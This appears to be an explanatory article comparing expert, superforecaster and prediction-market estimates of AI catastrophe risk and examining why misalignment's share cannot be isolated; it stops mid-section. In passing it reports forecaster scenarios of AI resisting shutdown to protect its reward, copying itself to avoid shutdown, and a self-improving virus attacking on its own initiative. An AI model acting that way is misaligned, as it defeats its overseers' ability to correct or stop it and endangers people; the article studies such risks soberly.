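AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 almost six times as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely.

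In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. That would be a reason to prefer the lower estimates if skill at predicting other people's answers carried over to predicting events as far off as the end of the century, which nobody can check yet. The superforecasters may also have scored well because they knew their colleagues, since they are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other. As Hadshar notes, they beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Only five AI experts were in the top-scoring group.

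The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quote figures from the full report: about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. People in effective altruism tend to rate AI risk highly, so a later panel with fewer of them could give a lower median.

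### AI's share of extinction risk

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1% from any cause and 0.38% from AI, so AI's share of their extinction risk was 38%. For catastrophe, the medians were 9.05% and 2.13%, so AI's share was about 24%. That share is lower mainly because they thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity but much less likely to kill nearly everyone.

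The 38% depends heavily on the denominator. The institute asked forecasters for the total risk directly instead of adding up the separate risks. The superforecasters' medians for extinction were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.012% for pathogens and 0.0043% for natural causes. These add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for the total. Dividing by this sum raises the AI share to 81%.

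This gap can arise without any forecaster contradicting themselves, because the medians of separate questions need not add up to the median of the total, particularly when a minority give very high answers. Some forecasters may also have allowed for causes the institute never mentioned. The pathogen figures came from a separate survey after the tournament, because some of the institute's funders worried that a public debate would spread dangerous information. Since the share could be 38% or 81% for the same forecasters, it is poorly suited to detecting a modest change over time.

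Dividing 3% by 6% to get an expert AI share of 50% would mix two groups. The 3% is the median among AI experts, while the 6% the institute publicised as the total is the median among experts in every field, including people who study nuclear weapons or disease. If AI experts saw more danger overall than the others did, their AI share could be well below 50%. Astral Codex Ten calls both groups "domain experts", which makes the difference easy to miss. The same problem affects catastrophe, where dividing the AI experts' 12% by the all-expert total of 20% would give 60%.

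### Why there is no misalignment share

The institute asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given year. That wording covers a misaligned AI that acts against people, and also seems to cover a terrorist who uses an AI that follows instructions to design a virus. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also gives the impression that the question didn't separate the two in *#200*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He describes asking how likely each domain was to be responsible for extinction, with no further division within a domain.

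The team summaries that Hadshar collected confirm that participants considered several kinds of disaster. One team described an AI that stops people from shutting it down in order to protect its reward. Another imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to prevent metal from corroding, without regard for the living things that need it. Both are examples of misalignment, but teams also discussed overconfident armed forces that adopt AI they don't understand and end up in a nuclear war, which is closer to structural risk. One scenario combined the two kinds of risk. In it, a military computer virus built with lax safety rules learns to improve itself and launches an attack on its own initiative. Each forecaster had to give a single number that covered all of these scenarios.

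The teams argued about whether advanced AI would be misaligned. Those who expected misalignment said that safety research was falling behind AI development and that developers might get only a few attempts. Others answered that the safety field was growing and that AI systems could help with the work. Nobody had to give a probability of misalignment, and one can't be calculated from the final forecasts.

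A forecaster could believe that misalignment was almost certain and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, if they thought an AI would struggle to kill all but 5,000 people. One team thought this difficulty was the most common argument against extinction. It suggested that even an AI determined to turn the world into paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village.

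The extinction forecasts can't stand in for misalignment either, because misalignment could also cause catastrophes that some people survive. Extinction may point more to misalignment than to misuse, since a hostile AI might hunt down survivors and a terrorist group probably could not. The superforecasters' extinction estimate is 18% of their catastrophe estimate, and the AI experts' is 25%, but these ratios don't give misalignment's share of the risk. Astral Codex Ten suggests several reasons why forecasters might expect AI to kill many people without killing everyone. AI might help terrorists build a biological weapon, which is misuse. Humans might also fight an AI and win, or lose and be allowed to live, and those outcomes would normally involve misalignment.

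In the tournament, superforecasters' spending preferences did not always match their probability estimates. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%, but they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. In the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks. They may have thought that AI was underfunded compared with nuclear risk, even though they considered it less dangerous.

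The XPT can therefore serve as a baseline for the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, as these groups saw it shortly before ChatGPT, but not for the risk from misalignment. Comparing even the overall risk with a later panel's estimate requires similar respondents. The AI experts' estimate was 12% in the XPT, and their median was 5% in the institute's spring 2026 panel. Experts may have become less afraid of misaligned AI or of terrorists using AI, or the institute may have asked different experts.

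### Sceptics and concerned experts in 2023

Part of the disagreement over AI was about whether it would become powerful. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied then put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The experts who replied put it at 6%, compared with 2% in the tournament, so their estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

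To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents work together to locate the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report, describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

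The groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which is a different outcome from the XPT's catastrophe. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had little to do with the arguments they heard. The fall from 25% to 20% also deserves little weight, because the median in a group of 11 is the sixth-highest answer, and one or two people changing their forecasts could account for it.

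The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for several more years without the danger appearing.

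The institute expected that even the answer to this question would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents, or roughly 5% of it. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 came close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, though it involved breaking into a company, not resisting shutdown. If the sceptics meant what they said in 2023, a follow-up with the same people should find that their views have changed at least somewhat.

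The two groups also had different cruxes. The best ones for the concerned participants tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the best ones for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore reassure the concerned participants but leave the sceptics' views mostly unchanged, since the sceptics did not expect misalignment to kill everyone this century in the first place.

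The project came closer than the XPT to asking about misaligned goals. The institute identified four long-range disagreements:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the second is directly about misalignment, and the institute's summary doesn't say how much of the gap that one explains. Disagreement about the speed of progress probably explains less than an outsider might expect, at least for ordinary cognitive work, because sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas.

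The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The sceptics spread this risk over the millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing.

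The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. This question is closer to measuring loss of control than misalignment, because human enfeeblement would also count. A separate forecast about "AI takeover" had a similar problem, and the institute acknowledges that its definition may not match what people consider a good or bad future.

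McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues extended the search for cruxes in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and produced 75 questions whose answers would change people's views of AI risk. They scored each question by how much people would learn from its answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. That outcome, too, combines all the ways AI might cause extinction.

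### Estimates of misaligned takeover

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, had already shown how to isolate the risk from misalignment. In a report on power-seeking AI, he broke the argument into premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The systems he had in mind have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position. His first four premises, for the period up to 2070, were roughly these:

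1. Building such systems will become possible and affordable (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still superficially attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with a very large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

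Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 13.5%

Hadshar rounds this to 14% and lists it beside the XPT's catastrophe forecasts. The estimates are hard to compare because an event can cost $1 trillion without killing anyone, let alone a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070 was 5%, which implies about a 37% chance that harm on this scale becomes an existential catastrophe.

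The third premise depends most directly on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose a year of using obedient chatbots persuades someone to lower its probability from 40% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the final estimate halves, from 5% to 2.5%. Asking the same people for these probabilities every year would be a good test of the claim that language models made misalignment look less likely. It would show whether a drop in the final estimate came from this premise or from something else, such as expecting powerful AI later.

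By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The revision shows that at least one careful forecaster became more worried about misalignment just before the period in question. It predates ChatGPT's release, so it isn't evidence against a fall that supposedly began afterwards.

Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong competitive record, gave a still higher estimate in 2022. Thirteen forecasters put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came before the kind of systems Carlsmith described. This is about twice the XPT experts' figure for AI catastrophes of every kind. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an AI could take over without killing 10% of humanity, and the XPT did not ask forecasters to assume that no other catastrophe would come first.

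Calculating a misalignment share from Samotsvety's 25% would require the same 13 people's estimate of takeover or catastrophe from all AI causes, with the same deadline and assumptions. Dividing the 25% by the experts' 12% would give an impossible share of more than 200%.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within about a century at 10% from unaligned AI and one in six from all causes. These estimates make misaligned AI 60% of all existential risk, but they don't give AI's total share of that risk or misalignment's share of AI risk. Hadshar's table also contains an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% for unaligned AI over a similar period, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's. With estimates this far apart, who answers a survey could easily affect the result more than any change of opinion.

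### How accurate were the forecasters?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, counting each date and variant separately, had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. If one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been a reason to trust its view of AI risk as well.

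On AI itself, both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
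| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' advantage here makes it harder to dismiss their concern as hype. But they also overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast technological change would make the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate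 on climate technology.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-range questions and their views of long-range risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The 38 questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI, so they tested general forecasting skill. The result doesn't show whether people who were right about AI progress in particular gave higher estimates of AI risk. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

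*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the XPT results, gives another reason for caution. People strongly convinced of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues think participants may have been looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and had more freedom to do so when no embarrassing result was due soon. That would also help explain why four months of argument changed so few minds. The pattern may also have a less critical explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

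The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Like the questions already settled, this one will test how well people predicted the pace of AI, and the answer will not depend on whether the resulting systems are aligned.

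## What did expert panels say in 2025 and 2026?

None of the main expert panels of 2025 and 2026 published an estimate of the share of AI risk that comes from misalignment. Three surveys from those years asked people which AI dangers they considered most serious, and misuse ranked first in all three. Only one of the three, a poll of 103 researchers, took place after the agent incidents of July 2026.

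The panels' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 also varied widely, from 0.08% to more than 20%. This is largely because one study defined "catastrophe" as more than 800 million deaths, while in another $100 billion of damage was enough.

### Catastrophe forecasts from LEAP

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed in waves since the summer of 2025. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. The institute's summary of that wave gives no sample size, but its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public who responded in August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

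The institute kept the XPT's definition of catastrophe and asked how likely AI was to cause one directly. Forecasters gave separate answers for different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave the following answers.

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
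|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Over the longer periods, experts rated the rapid scenario five times as dangerous as the slow one. For 2030, they rated it more than twelve times as dangerous, though both estimates are small.

Each figure assumes that its scenario comes true. To get an overall probability, a forecaster also has to decide how likely each scenario is. With only these two scenarios, the calculation would be:

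overall risk = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

Someone who accepts the median figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance has an overall risk of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If they later raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their overall risk rises by two thirds, to 6%, even though they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous either kind of AI would be or whether it would be misaligned. This could easily happen, because researchers have kept moving their forecasts earlier. In the last AI Impacts survey, the date by which they gave HLMI an even chance moved another five years closer, to 2042, according to Portfolio.

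*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario in the panel's 2025 questionnaire described something close to AGI by the end of 2030. The slow scenario sounds much more modest in the institute's summary of Wave 9. But if the full wording in Wave 9 still resembled the 2025 version, the 2% would be an estimate for quite powerful AI, and forecasters would presumably give a lower figure for a world where progress really stalled.

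### The AI share in LEAP

The institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. It then divided each respondent's AI estimate by their total and took the median of those ratios. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow scenario.

This method is better than dividing one group median by another, although both give the same result in the rapid scenario, where the medians were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. The difference in total risk between the scenarios seems to come almost entirely from AI. In the rapid scenario, subtracting 10 from 15 leaves 5 percentage points of risk from other causes. In the slow scenario, a 2% AI risk and a 30% AI share imply a total of about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7 points. The calculation is rough, because the difference between two medians may not equal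 the median difference, but it gives no sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to make other threats much better or worse.

An AI share of 67% is compatible with any misalignment share. Two forecasters could both put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, with 10 points of that from AI. If one attributes 8 of those 10 points to misaligned AI and the other attributes 2, their misalignment shares are 80% and 20%. The institute already had each person's total for AI, so one more question, about catastrophe through misalignment, would have let it calculate the misalignment share.

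The reasons forecasters gave suggest that the two shares could move in opposite directions. Those with a high AI share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while those with a low AI share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. A forecaster in the first group might count a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe because AI had sped up the decisions leading to it. Counting more such wars and pandemics raises their AI share but lowers their misalignment share, because most of the added risk is misuse or structural risk.

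### The dangers LEAP forecasters named

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This structural concern applies whether the disaster involves a rogue system or a terrorist. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

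The institute gives more detail about the possible causes of a much smaller event, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately weaponising AI.

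This is not a ranking of the causes of catastrophe. A bad software update to a power grid could do $100 billion of damage, but it is hard to see how it would kill 800 million people. The superforecasters distinguished sharply between the two events. They thought the smaller one more likely than the experts did, but gave a catastrophe by 2100 less than half the experts' probability.

Some other Wave 9 questions covered specific dangers. One, on cybercrime, was mostly about misuse. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many forecasters pointed to deepfakes and personalised scams. Another question was about a structural risk, and experts saw roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies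 would become authoritarian by 2040. The published highlights contain no comparable forecast for misaligned AI.

### Has the risk changed since the XPT?

LEAP and the XPT have the same organiser, death threshold and final year (2100), so their forecasts can look like measurements in a single series.

| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP Wave 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 AI experts | a broad panel, including economists and think-tank staff |
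| Procedure | months of team debate | a survey with written reasons |
| Scenarios | none | slow and rapid progress, besides an overall forecast |
| Experts' median for AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 5% overall, 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Superforecasters' median | 2.13% | 2.4% overall |
| AI share | about 24% (superforecasters, ratio of medians) | about 30% if slow, 67% if rapid (experts, median of ratios) |

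The change of panel could account for the whole fall in the experts' estimate. Economists and think-tank staff made up 157 of the 277 experts in Wave 2. If they made up a similar share of Wave 9 and all answered 5% or less, the median would be at most 5%, even if every computer scientist on the panel still answered 12%.

The comparison between superforecasters is fairer because they come from the same small community. Their median hardly moved, even though AI had advanced faster than the XPT's superforecasters predicted. This is weak evidence that generalist forecasters' overall fear of an AI catastrophe stayed about the same between 2022 and the spring of 2026. The share they attribute to misalignment could still have changed.

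The AI shares are too different to compare. They come from different groups and different formulas, and LEAP's assume a particular speed of progress.

LEAP would be a good way to detect change if the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its risk questions, but it had not done so by the summer of 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the first question it repeated, in Wave 8, was about AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the wave after Wave 9, the risk survey, and that wave asked about health, wealth and other benefits. Wave 9 is a useful baseline for overall AI risk because it was taken just weeks before the Hugging Face hack, but there is no later survey to compare it with yet.

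### Misalignment among 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to comparing misalignment directly with other dangers. The late-2025 study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including misaligned AI. The MIT FutureTech and University of Queensland estimates that Scribner reproduced come from this study.

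The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective safety measures.

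| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The 17% for misalignment is calculated from Saeri and colleagues' report that mitigations lower it by 8 points, to 9%. On this measure, misalignment is close to the other leading risks. Even its four-point gap with weapons and cyberattacks could be noise, because the 95% confidence interval for that risk runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

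Misalignment ranks lower on average severity, falling outside the top five risks, which include false information, even though the table shows that experts thought misalignment more likely to be catastrophic. The most likely explanation is that they expected false information to be fairly harmful in almost any scenario, while they thought misalignment might turn out to be either a minor problem or a disaster. Saeri and colleagues do report more disagreement about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

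"Dangerous capabilities", the category at the top of the table, also includes some misalignment. It covers systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, and it includes the resulting harm whether it comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a weapon. An expert could reasonably have counted an AI system designing a pathogen in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it under dangerous capabilities, misalignment or both. Misalignment could rank first or well down the list depending on where such cases are counted.

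These figures can't be turned into a misalignment share. The study has no estimate for AI catastrophe as a whole, and the separate risks can't be added up to get one, because experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, which would total at least 180%. Each risk was also rated by a different group of 34 to 163 people, since experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Experts may worry more about the risk they specialize in, whether that is misalignment or cyberattacks.

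One question avoided this last problem by letting all the experts choose from all 24 risks. When asked which three concerned them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% picked power centralisation and 22.1% picked disinformation. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Misalignment was not in the whole panel's top five, although the experts who knew about it thought it nearly as likely to be catastrophic as the other leading risks.

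The Delphi study's probabilities look high. LEAP's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in any way by 2031. The Delphi experts gave almost as high a chance to harm from dangerous capabilities alone, with a much higher threshold for deaths. However, the Delphi study also counted intangible harm, and its figures are means, which a few very high estimates can raise. Recruitment may matter too, because some participants nominated themselves through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such volunteers may be more concerned than other experts.

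The three rounds took place within three months and were meant to let participants learn from each other's reasoning, so this isn't a study of changing opinion either. A repeat with the same experts in late 2026 would be far more informative, especially if it included a question about all AI risks together.

### National security professionals and loss of control

People who work in national security are less likely than AI researchers to have a professional stake in the alignment debate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 of them, including current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

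Misuse by adversaries was the leading threat to US national security, with 72% of respondents placing it in their top three. Automated disinformation came second. The respondents' job is to think about adversaries, so this is roughly what one would expect. The question also asked about threats to one country's security, which are not the same as causes of global catastrophe.

In the survey, 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain that control. This figure is the share of respondents who expected the event, not the probability the group gave it. The scenario also does not require misalignment, since enfeeblement would count too.

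Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050, so the median answer was below 5%. Even so, 61% of those who gave both an estimate of the risk and a level they considered acceptable put the risk at or above that level.

Respondents to the cybersecurity questions also considered whether operators could regain control of a rogue cyber AI. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Almost half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed. In the foreword to the full report (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a retired Air Force general and the institute's chief executive write that this community can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

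Speakers at the survey's launch event made respondents sound much more worried than their answers showed. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes one of the survey's authors telling the audience that respondents are "very confident" AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The published figure is one third of respondents. Another speaker said that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. In fact 33% thought so, and another 37% expected it within two or three years.

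### Surveys after the July incidents

Like the AI Impacts results, most of the other expert figures circulating in autumn 2026 were older than they looked. The Delphi study was published in June but used answers from the previous autumn. LEAP's risk wave closed on 10 June and the national security survey on 15 July, before the Hugging Face hack became public. The summit survey of AI safety leaders was older too. None of these surveys can show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

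In a later poll by Cybernews, an online publication, 39.2% of the researchers questioned wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, 54.9% in total. This is almost certainly the survey behind Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, a Digital Journal article of 7 November which reports that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop that development.

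Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). All had published or contributed to papers on AI, including some not yet peer-reviewed. Asked about the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse, 28.2% structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% misalignment.

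About three months after the hack, and a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, only a fifth of these researchers considered misalignment the biggest risk. This is evidence against the view that the incidents made it researchers' main worry. It doesn't show whether concern had risen, because the share choosing misalignment in June might have been 10% or 30%. The sample is also small enough that chance alone could move a figure of 20% by about eight points in either direction, so it is uncertain whether misalignment or structural risk ranked higher, though misuse probably ranked above misalignment.

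The 20.4% is also a share of researchers, which can differ greatly from a share of risk. Suppose all 103 researchers believed that misuse accounts for 45% of the danger, misalignment for 40% and structural effects for 15%. All of them would choose misuse, and misalignment would get 0%. Misuse in this poll also included spreading disinformation, which is very unlikely to cause mass death.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents to the October 2026 survey gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. The questions and samples differ too much to conclude that alarm had fallen, but if alarm among researchers had risen dramatically, the October 2026 figure would probably have been higher. However,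 30.4% of the October 2026 respondents found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible.

One survey asked AI researchers to describe their worries in their own words. Ananya Karanam of University College London, the main coder of thousands of their answers, reports that only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for other misuse. The 3% covers only the most extreme outcome of misalignment, so it doesn't contradict the Cybernews figure of 20.4%.

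The other surveys from these months polled the general public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With samples of that size, a three-point rise could be chance. In an AP-NORC poll a week later, 81% of Americans considered it very important to keep AI under human control, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. But 77% said the same about protecting workers from its effects.

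## What do prediction markets and forecasting platforms show?

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median probability that AI would be to blame for a global catastrophe, if one occurred, fell from 37% in October 2024 to about 25% a year later. The timing of this drop fits Bloomberg's account of the doomers losing the argument better than any of the surveys do. But the forecast is closer to a measure of AI's share of catastrophic risk than of misalignment's share of AI risk, and a few dozen people could have moved it. One market on Manifold, a prediction market platform, separates misalignment from misuse, but it has only 12 traders.

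Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, without betting. Manifold users buy and sell shares with a play currency called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.14 corresponds to a probability of 14%.

### The Ragnarök questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, which a user called Tamay began in October 2018, covers global catastrophes and their possible causes. One question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100, a threshold close to the one in the forecasting studies. Another is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode".

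The definition of "failure-mode" is broader than the term suggests, covering some misuse as well as misalignment and malfunction. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of forecasts from about early 2025, quotes it as a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". Autonomous weapons that killed a tenth of humanity on a general's orders could meet that definition. A pandemic caused by a virus that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help probably would not, since the virus would be the principal cause and the series has a separate question for engineered organisms.

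The table gives the community median for both questions. Some dates are approximate, but the rising number of forecasters shows the order.

| Date | AI is the cause, given a catastrophe | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| September to October 2024 | 35% to 37% (368 people) | 30% (347 people) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 36.9% (380) | 35% (368) |
| Early 2025 | 30% (384) | no value |
| Second half of 2025 | 28% (410) | 35% (398) |
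| October to November 2025 | 25% to 27% (422) | 35% (413) |
| June 2026 | 25% (468) | no value |

These medians start almost two years after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to it. Metaculus used to calculate a second figure that gave more weight to forecasters with good records. On that measure, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023, and AI's share of the summed forecasts for all causes in the series rose from about 32% to 49%. One would expect both figures to have fallen if obedient chatbots had made AI failures look unlikely.

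The weighted figures and the medians don't belong in one series, because they can differ widely even on the same day. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives both for the probability, implied by the Ragnarök questions, that the population falls by more than 95%. The community median was 12.16% and the weighted figure was 3.66%. A jump from 6% in 2023 to 11% in 2024 could come entirely from switching between the two measures.

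The later fall in the medians is more likely to reflect a real change, though it is noisy. On Metaculus, the median for the AI question fell from 36.9% to 30% while the number of forecasters rose only from 380 to 384. Either existing forecasters revised their answers or the few new ones had a large effect, which is possible because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. The median was 25% by the time 422 people had answered.

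The pessimistic end of the distribution moved most. In the winter of 2024–25, the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. In the second half of 2025, according to Metaculus, it ran from 13% to 54%. Some people who had been almost sure that AI would be the cause may have become less certain, or less worried forecasters may have joined. The forecast for a catastrophe of any kind was 35% in both December 2024 and August 2025, so growing fear of other dangers doesn't easily explain AI's smaller share.

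The June 2026 value predates the Hugging Face hack by a month. The median had not started to recover by then.

### Calculating an implied share

The two questions together imply a probability of AI catastrophe:

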